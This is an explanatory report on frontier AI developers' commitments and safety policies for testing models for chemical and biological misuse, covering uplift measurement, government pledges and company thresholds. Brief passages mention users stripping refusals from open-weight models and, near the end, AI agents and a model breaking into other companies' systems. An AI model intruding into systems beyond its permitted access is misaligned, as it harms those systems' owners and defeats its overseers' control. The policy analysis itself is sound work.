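# Frontier AI Safety Policies and Commitments to Test for Chemical and Biological Misuse

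## What chemical and biological misuse testing is, and why developers are asked to do it

Chemical and biological misuse testing checks whether an AI model could help someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Developers do much of it themselves, usually before they release a model, with help from hired specialists and government institutes. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. Some tests consist of exam-style questions. In others, experts try to get harmful help from the model, a practice called red-teaming, or researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. These tests are collectively called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Safeguards include refusals, input and output filters, user vetting,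 and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Many documents group chemical and biological (chem-bio) risks with radiological and nuclear risks under the term CBRN.

Developers have committed to this testing through several kinds of commitment, some more binding than others. A government-brokered pledge is a voluntary public promise that companies make at a government's request, as seven did at the White House in July 2023. A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and how it will respond to the results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for developers to meet legal duties under the EU AI Act.

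### Uplift

Much of what a chatbot can explain about toxins or pathogens is already in textbooks and online, so a correct answer alone does not show that the model adds danger. Testers therefore measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline, most often internet search alone.

Uplift can be expressed as the difference between two success rates or as their ratio. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading language models. One task was to keep a standard line of cells alive and growing, a harmless and routine laboratory skill. The success rate was 55.3% in the internet-only group and 68.8% in the group with models, so the uplift was 13.5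 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.25. With groups of this size, the gap could still be due to chance (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off), so this example illustrates the calculation but does not prove that the models helped.

The difference between two success rates can leave a very different impression from their ratio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The difference, about 12 percentage points, is slightly smaller than in the cell-culture task, but the ratio is about 3.4. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, while the ratio gives the proportional growth in the number of people who succeed, which can be large even where success stays rare.

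Some studies report a third figure, the odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 17% is odds of roughly 1 to 5. A rise from 5% to 17% therefore multiplies the odds by almost four. The headline result of Zhang and colleagues, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without saying so, and most readers will take it for a ratio of success rates, which would be smaller. In the cell-culture example, the odds ratio is about 1.8, while the ratio of success rates is 1.25.

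The term "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares definitions and finds that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK government's institute ties the term to what bad actors could do in the real world. OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant a change in score from one model version to the next. The paper also explains the case for assigning AI use at random. People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more able to begin with, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would wrongly attribute their advantage to the model.

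The choice of baseline also matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an unresolved trade-off. If testers compare each new model with the tools available that year, many small increases in helpfulness can add up to a large one without any single model looking much more helpful than the other tools. A fixed baseline, such as the resources available online in 2023, avoids this problem but each year becomes less representative of the conditions in which an attacker would act.

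### Whose ability, and at which stage

An uplift figure means little unless the tester states whose ability it measures, because help that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be useless to a specialist. In most policies, a novice has at most a basic scientific education and no laboratory career. A trained scientist has a relevant doctorate and may act alone or in a small group. A well-funded team has several specialists, proper equipment and time, and the most capable teams of this kind are state programmes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025 its members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people who try to develop biological weapons, though several also had thresholds for experts.

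These categories reflect two separate fears. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models would mainly give more people access to existing capabilities. He expected biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to design proteins or other agents, to increase the maximum harm that already skilled actors could cause. He also expected the two to converge as language models became an easy way to operate the design tools.

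Most human studies recruit novices, which may understate the problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level biology could gain more than beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the models' effect on cell culture work and found no sign that it did, but nearly all their participants were inexperienced, so the check could easily have missed a difference.

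It also matters which stage of the process a model helps with. Making and using a weapon generally involves design, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, and release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at each of these four stages and that the stages are independent. Their chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A model that raises the chance at one stage to five in ten raises the overall chance to one in 2,000, which is five times higher but still remote. A model that does the same at every stage raises it to one in 16. This is the reason to test each stage for its own bottlenecks, and to be cautious about judging the danger of a whole project from a score on one part of it.

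### Safeguards off and safeguards on

When a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored refusals as zero when they ran models alone on a set of virology tasks, so the averages reflect both ability and the effects of safety training. To measure ability separately, developers test with safeguards off, often using a helpful-only model, which hasn't had the training that makes it refuse. They also work on elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability through better prompts, added tools or further training. Sandbrink called for this in 2023, arguing that such modifications could bring out new capabilities.

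Developers are also asked to test their models because safeguards can fail. Users find ways around them, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stressed this point in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Meta had just released its Llama 2 models, and an uncensored version of one of them appeared online within a day.

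Tests with safeguards on measure how much help a determined user could get from the product as sold. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is called residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes assessing the model's underlying ability first and the residual risk second. If that ability crosses a capability threshold, a level at which the policy calls for stronger protection or a halt, the developer must judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or train it further.

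Testing only a model's abilities exaggerates the danger if the model is well guarded, while testing only its refusals doesn't show what it could do for someone who stole it or got past its safeguards. Safeguards in 2025 were less of an obstacle than developers might have wished. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past them, though this is weak evidence that they had none.

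### Why chemistry and biology came early

Chem-bio risk closely fits the Frontier Model Forum's criteria for including a risk in these policies: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible way it could happen, and the damage may be sudden or irreversible. An infectious agent can spread beyond where it is released, and nobody can recall it. There was also little need to argue over whether such weapons are wrong, since treaties had already condemned them in 1925 and 1972.

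Chemical and biological knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both medicine and weapons. Removing it from a model would make the model less useful to researchers and students, so developers have to find out where useful help becomes dangerous.

The first widely noticed alarm concerned chemistry and came from drug-discovery software, not a chatbot. In 2022 the drug-development company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and its academic partners described how the company had redirected its own software to design toxic molecules. The software produced 40,000 candidates within hours, some of them known chemical weapons agents, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, rightly notes that the exercise showed how easily someone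 could redirect such a tool, but not whether the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. The researchers also briefed the White House science office after the exercise, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

Language models followed in 2023. OpenAI ran an early form of pre-release testing on GPT-4, and in June *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) reported a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three small groups of students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about the causes of pandemics and obtained information relevant to several stages of misuse. The researchers concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, and called for outside experts to test new models before release. The exercise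 could not establish the first conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The researchers also described it as qualitative and conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably take a non-expert through the whole process.

The call for testing was more successful. A month later, the White House commitments named biosecurity among the risks that testing should cover, and in the CNAS commentary the analyst Caleb Withers cited the 2022 chemical exercise in explaining why. Since then, biology has received most of the attention. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* makes the same complaint about the past two decades of dual-use debate, and the human uplift trials discussed here all concern biology.

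### The case that skill, materials and intent matter more

Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, reviewed the studies published up to then. The MIT exercise lacked a baseline. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 both had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. All three dealt only with information and planning. An attacker would still need materials, equipment, a suitable laboratory and the practical skill to use it. The paper concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk.

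The argument from skill rests on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down. Sandbrink distinguishes kinds of tacit knowledge that AI might affect differently. A chatbot may be largely unable to teach muscle memory, such as the feel of a laboratory pipette, but it may be able to provide undocumented tweaks that an expert could put into words, or knowledge scattered across several fields.

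Laboratory studies give the sceptics some support. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was based on the view that untrained people are often held back more by a lack of skill than a lack of knowledge. During preparation, an early version of the AI assistant kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the pilot, three of five people with AI finished a harmless task at the first attempt, compared with one of five without, but these groups are too small to support a conclusion. In the larger trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models did not raise the share of novices who completed the full laboratory sequence, and the groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

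Lack of intent is another barrier. Sandbrink thought that very few people had the motive to carry out an attack with an engineered pathogen, but he added that more people may try if AI makes the work look achievable.

This case is strong against the claim that a chatbot turned any malicious person of 2023 or 2024 into a weapons maker, but it is weaker as a forecast. A small study that finds no significant effect has not shown that there is none, and every model in these trials dates from 2025 or earlier, several generations back. The case also applies mostly to novices, since a trained scientist already has the hands-on skill and may lack only a piece of specialist knowledge. It is not an argument against testing. Peppin and colleagues asked for better experiments, with proper controls and attention to the whole chain from idea to release, and the people who raised the alarm wanted much the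 same.

### Chronology

- March 2022: *Nature Machine Intelligence* publishes the drug-discovery exercise.
- June 2023: The MIT classroom exercise and Sandbrink's article appear.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that makes biological threats a focus of AI testing; President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
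- November 2023: Governments and companies discuss biological risk at the Bletchley Park summit in the UK.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its first frontier safety policy, three months after Anthropic's.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act becomes law.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
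- February 2026: Hong and colleagues report the largest public laboratory trial of uplift to that date.

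## The 2023 White House commitments and the pledges governments brokered afterwards

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI, set out in full in the White House document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Three directly concern chem-bio testing: commitments 1 (red-teaming), 2 (sharing information) and 6 (public reports). Later pledges mostly repeat these promises or fill gaps in them.

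### What the companies promised about chem-bio testing

Under commitment 1, companies promise to red-team their models internally and externally for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. They also promise a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models, with "significant attention" to five subjects. The first is "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", on the grounds that a system might lower barriers to entry for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. The other four are cyber capabilities, tool use (including control of physical systems), self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The list omits nuclear risk, which many later policies include as part of CBRN.

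The phrase "barriers to entry" suits concerns about novice uplift better than concerns about what AI could add to the work of a skilled scientist or a state programme. The commitment also sets no baseline, so each company decides what counts as a lowered barrier and what to compare its model with.

The promise of external testing is loosely worded. Companies commit to "drawing on independent domain experts", which a company could arguably do by paying a biologist to help write questions that its own staff then put to the model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet released the same day, describes a firmer commitment: testing would take place before release, and independent experts would carry out part of it. The detailed wording of commitment 1 covers "major public releases" but does not specify when the testing must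 happen. The fact sheet mentions biosecurity but not chemistry.

In commitment 2, companies agree to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Most concretely, they promise to set up or join a forum that develops shared standards. Five days after the White House announced the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which later worked on chem-bio thresholds. Commitment 2 does not oblige companies to share any particular test result, so a developer could withhold a red-team finding that its model gave serious help with a pathogen and still cite its membership of the Forum.

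Under commitment 6, companies publish a report on every significant new model release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations they conducted and the results of adversarial testing, but companies disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is responsible. Such an exception is necessary in this field because a full account of which questions a model answered well, and how, might help an attacker. But the company alone decides what to leave out, and it need not say that it has left anything out or show the omitted material to a government. The document's introduction does not mention the exception and describes companies as making the results public.

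Under commitment 1, companies also promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, so readers should at least learn how a company tested. Two other commitments concern safeguards. Commitment 3 covers protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and commitment 4 covers bounties or prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses after release.

### Which models the commitments cover

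Commitments that refer to particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The testing commitment therefore did not cover models the companies were already selling. It also did not cover Meta's newly released Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, even though Meta had published its weights.

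The word "current" can be read two ways. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every major model released since then. If it means the time of each model's release, they cover only models that beat everything then on the market, and a developer that always trails its rivals slightly might never have to test. The second reading makes little sense for chemical and biological risk, since a model that merely equals the best available one can give an attacker just as much help.

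The commitments' use of "overall" also excludes the specialised systems that Sandbrink expected to increase the maximum harm. A biological design tool may outperform every chatbot at designing proteins, but it is not more powerful overall than GPT-4.

### What the text leaves out

The introduction to the July 2023 commitments refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but none of the eight commitments sets a rule for when to withhold a model. If a company tested a new model and the biologists it hired concluded that it would greatly help a novice with biological misuse, the company could still publish a cautious summary, release the model the same day and claim to have kept its promises on red-teaming and reporting.

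That gap exists because the text sets no capability threshold, and therefore no pass mark. It also doesn't prescribe a test, so a quiz, a week of expert probing or a controlled trial with novices would each count as red-teaming. It sets no deadline for the first test or the first report, and names no agency to check and no consequence for a company that neither tests nor reports.

Leaving out a specific test was reasonable in July 2023. The document describes safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry, which was a fair description when the classroom exercise at MIT was only weeks old and had no comparison group. Any test specified then would probably have become outdated. But the state of the science does not explain why the commitments had no deadline or enforcer. They lacked both because they were a voluntary stopgap, which the White House acknowledged by calling them only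 a first step towards binding obligations.

### How long the commitments last, and who made them

The commitments have no expiry date. The companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, so a change of administration or the withdrawal of an executive order does not end them.

The clause is less clear about what would end the promise, because it does not specify whose regulations count. A company with customers in Europe or California might argue that the EU's rules or a state law has already replaced its promise. Another company could answer that neither covers "substantially the same issues", which include watermarks and research on bias as well as weapons. The word "intend" also weakens the promise, since a company can change its intentions without breaking its word.

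The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. Several of these companies were not building frontier language models, so commitment 1 had little practical effect on them. Elon Musk's xAI, announced in the same month as the original pledge, did not join.

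The commitments are vague, but they gave outsiders a public list to compare with companies' actions, and researchers have since scored the signatories against it.

### The executive order that made reporting compulsory

The administration had announced in July that it was preparing an executive order, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main new element for chemical and biological testing was a reporting requirement. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to require companies developing the most powerful models to inform the federal government about their training runs, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results.

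The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which included models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Until officials wrote a better technical test, the order used computing power as a proxy, covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so the order could cover the biological design tools that the July commitments had left out.

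Executive Order 14110 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report to the government, but not to the public, the results of any testing they had done on whether their models made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The order did not require any particular chemical or biological test, so a company that had done no such testing had no results to report. The interim requirement did not mention chemical weapons.

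President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty less than 15 months after the order was issued. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which he issued that July, covered model evaluations and biosecurity but was addressed mainly to federal agencies rather than to companies. The voluntary commitments were weaker than the order but, by their own wording, remained in effect after it was revoked.

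### The UK's request for company policies

The British government instead encouraged leading developers to publish their own safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 27 October it issued a guide to what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine processes. Six correspond to promises companies had made in July, including red-teaming, reporting and protecting model weights. Two of the other three cover monitoring misuse and controlling training data.

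The remaining process, "responsible capability scaling", matters most for chem-bio testing because it links test results to decisions, which the White House text does not do. A developer assesses a model's risks before training and before release. It sets risk thresholds in advance and attaches specific safeguards to each one. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer puts the safeguards in place, then assesses the remaining risk. If the developer can't put them in place, it should be ready to pause development or release.

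The guide also recommends basing each threshold on specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. Developers can set a lower "buffer" threshold to trigger action early, which makes it less likely that a model will pass the dangerous level between two rounds of tests. The UK government conceded that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, and it recommended also considering expert forecasts and unexpected findings. A developer would inform the authorities when a model met a threshold and again before release, a step that the 2023 White House commitments do not include.

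The paper imposed no obligations. The government presented it as a set of options and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. Its example of a threshold was a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, so each company still had to work out the equivalent threshold for a pathogen or a nerve agent. The paper's influence came through the next pledge, which turned its main ideas into promises.

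### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up summit in May 2024, where 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Almost all the signatories of the White House pledge were American, but the Seoul signatories also included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Cohere, from Canada, signed both.

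Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks were to set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it, and how the company would stay below them. The UK government announced that companies would take advice on these thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that companies also agreed to assess risk at every stage of a model's life and to keep investing in their ability to evaluate it. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, a company would not develop or deploy the model.

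The Seoul pledge went well beyond the 2023 White House commitments, which a company could keep while releasing any model it liked. A Seoul signatory that found a model's risk intolerable and released it anyway would clearly break its commitment. The pledge was also the first of these to set a deadline, so outsiders could check which companies had published a framework by then.

The pledge's weak point is that each company sets its own terms. The company decides which risks are severe, at what level they become intolerable, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Nothing in the pledge prevents it from moving a threshold once a model comes close. Two companies could get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions without either breaking the pledge.

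The companies' text also does not name chemical or biological weapons. The White House commitments had singled out biological and chemical risks, but here the companies reaffirmed internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" in general. A developer could in principle publish a framework that left out chemical and biological risk. Governments were more specific. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example. That agreement committed governments to develop proposals but placed no duty on developers.

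The pledge is similarly loose on outside scrutiny. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, companies' approaches were to be "appropriately transparent" to external actors, including governments. Signatories agreed to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so.

### The White House accord of September 2026

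US policy returned to voluntary pledges in 2026. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the outcome was not made public, so outsiders can't check whether it covers testing for chemical and biological misuse.

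The next agreement was a public one, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" in the title simply means AI and is Trump's preferred name for it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Only four of the seven companies from July 2023 signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

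The accord consists of four "layers of controls and audits", and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the wording of each:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
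- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord addresses chem-bio risk in its first layer, where companies agree to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It does not mention red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations or uplift. Monitoring a model's capabilities is hard without testing it, so the commitment can fairly be read to include some chem-bio testing, but the signatories did not promise any particular kind or amount.

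The accord goes further than the 2023 text in one respect. Its monitoring "during training and deployment" covers models that a company trains and uses internally, whereas commitment 1 applies only to major public releases. The external audit is also new, but it covers only the company's controls. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its own biology tests as planned without testing the model or judging whether the tests were any good. The outside red teams promised in 2023 examine the model directly.

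The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord contains no penalties, supervising agency, auditor qualifications or testing methods, and that companies need not publish the audit reports. The accord also sets no thresholds and includes no promise to withhold a model. It therefore commits companies to less than the Seoul commitments did on when to withhold a model and what to publish. Five of its six signatories (all but xAI) had already promised public reports under the 2023 commitments.

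Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, argues that it may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks a public promise. If so, the same applies to the 2023 commitments, which were just as public. A regulator would have to show what the company promised and that it did otherwise. That would be easy if a company failed to hire any auditor, but hard if its biology tests were thin, since the accord sets no standard for them.

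### Deadlines and related pledges in late 2026

The administration then tried to make the accord more concrete. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "biosecurity and dual-use applications", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for its controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

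Companies also agreed to announce by the end of December a roadmap for technical controls in critical areas. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement, which describes these areas as "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". The phrase no longer includes chemical threats. According to the statement, the controls are meant to stop models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from a person asking a model for help with a toxin. That emphasis is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, but the first milestones may therefore do little for chem-bio testing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a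 company that misses the dates.

Other pledges from the same weeks are even more general. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), issued on 10 November, governments describe the risks of frontier models as global and say that no single state or company can manage them. The Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, commit Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

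### What each instrument adds

The table includes the executive order, which was law and not a pledge, because it belongs to the same sequence.

| Instrument | Testing | Thresholds | Outside testers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Red-teaming of major public releases, with "significant attention" to bio, chemical and radiological risks | None | Companies draw on independent experts | A report on each significant release, except for results that are too risky to disclose |
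| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | No compulsory chem-bio test; companies report the results they have | A computing threshold for reporting, but none for danger | None required | None; results go to the government |
| UK *Emerging processes*, October 2023 (optional guide) | Risk assessment before training and release, then monitoring | Testable levels set in advance, with buffers and planned safeguards | Independent evaluators help verify safety claims | Companies may publish thresholds; they inform governments when a model meets one |
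| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risk assessment across the model's life; chem-bio not named | Each company sets its own and does not proceed if it cannot stay below them | Companies explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | A safety framework by early 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitoring during training and deployment, with biosecurity and chemical threats named | None | An external auditor assesses the company's controls | None required |

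## Where company policies set the chemical and biological thresholds

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish thresholds for severe risks, but each could word its own. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed this kind of policy, counted twelve developers that had published one. Capability thresholds come first on its list of what the policies share.

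A complete chemical or biological threshold specifies who the model helps, how much it helps them, whether the weapon is known or new, how much harm could follow, and what the tester compares the model with. Most of the thresholds below omit at least one of these.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, sets two levels. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could have done without the model. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the term refers to people with some scientific education, not the general public.

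The baseline is "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. Any help a chatbot adds beyond those tools therefore counts towards the threshold, even if rival products now offer the same help. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, but it is hard to test against because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021, and search engines now often show AI-written answers.

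OpenAI sets the scale of harm outside the High definition, in another part of the document that defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It associates High with the risk that terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents become more likely and more frequent.

A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", for example one comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. This second criterion covers existing agents under legal control as well as new ones, but not chemical weapons. It requires no comparison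 with a baseline because it concerns what the model can do alone.

Chemistry gets less attention in the tests too. OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but it prioritizes biological evaluations because it believes biological threats could do more damage, and it uses those evaluations as indicators for the whole category. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but a model with unusual skill in chemistry and only moderate skill in biology could meet the written definition of High while scoring below it on the tests.

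In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework, to meet its obligations under California law and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document has three CBRN tiers, and the upper two repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. But the new document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, a far lower bar than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework.

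The lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor uplift to experts. It sets no baseline date, whereas the middle tier uses a 2021 baseline. A model could therefore fit both tiers if it adds little to what people can find today but is a large improvement on the tools of 2021. The tiers' examples are also hard to tell apart. The lowest tier includes unprompted troubleshooting of common failures, and the middle tier includes "accurate and successful troubleshooting".

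These definitions may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The reasons concerned cyber capabilities and a model that broke into another company's systems, not chemistry or biology. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 30 October. *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (Infobae, 2026) reported that the company had classed a new biology model as High and below Critical.

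### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic also separates help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). The wording of both comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026.

CB-1 covers AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and then deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background, so the novice it describes is similar to OpenAI's. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

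Anthropic's CB-1 threshold includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's High level covers only creating one. A model that helped novices produce an agent but not release it might therefore reach High without reaching CB-1. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also states no baseline for its threshold. A tester could compare the model with textbooks, today's internet or last year's chatbots, and would find less uplift with each successive baseline.

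The scale of harm is also loosely defined. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It declines to adopt any legal definition that includes a number. Most people would call a chemical attack that killed several hundred people a catastrophe, but it would not destabilise global systems.

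CB-2 concerns novel weapons. It applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team using such a system could design and deploy an agent from start to finish, work for which it would otherwise have had to recruit one of "a small number of world-leading specialists". Footnotes pin down most of the loose terms:

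- The team has, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international programmes.
- The small number of specialists is in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

This is the most fully specified threshold in any of the policies discussed here. It took its present form only in May 2026.

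### How Anthropic rewrote CB-2

Anthropic has described its upper threshold in three ways within 14 months. Version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025, added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced state programmes with "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" them create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

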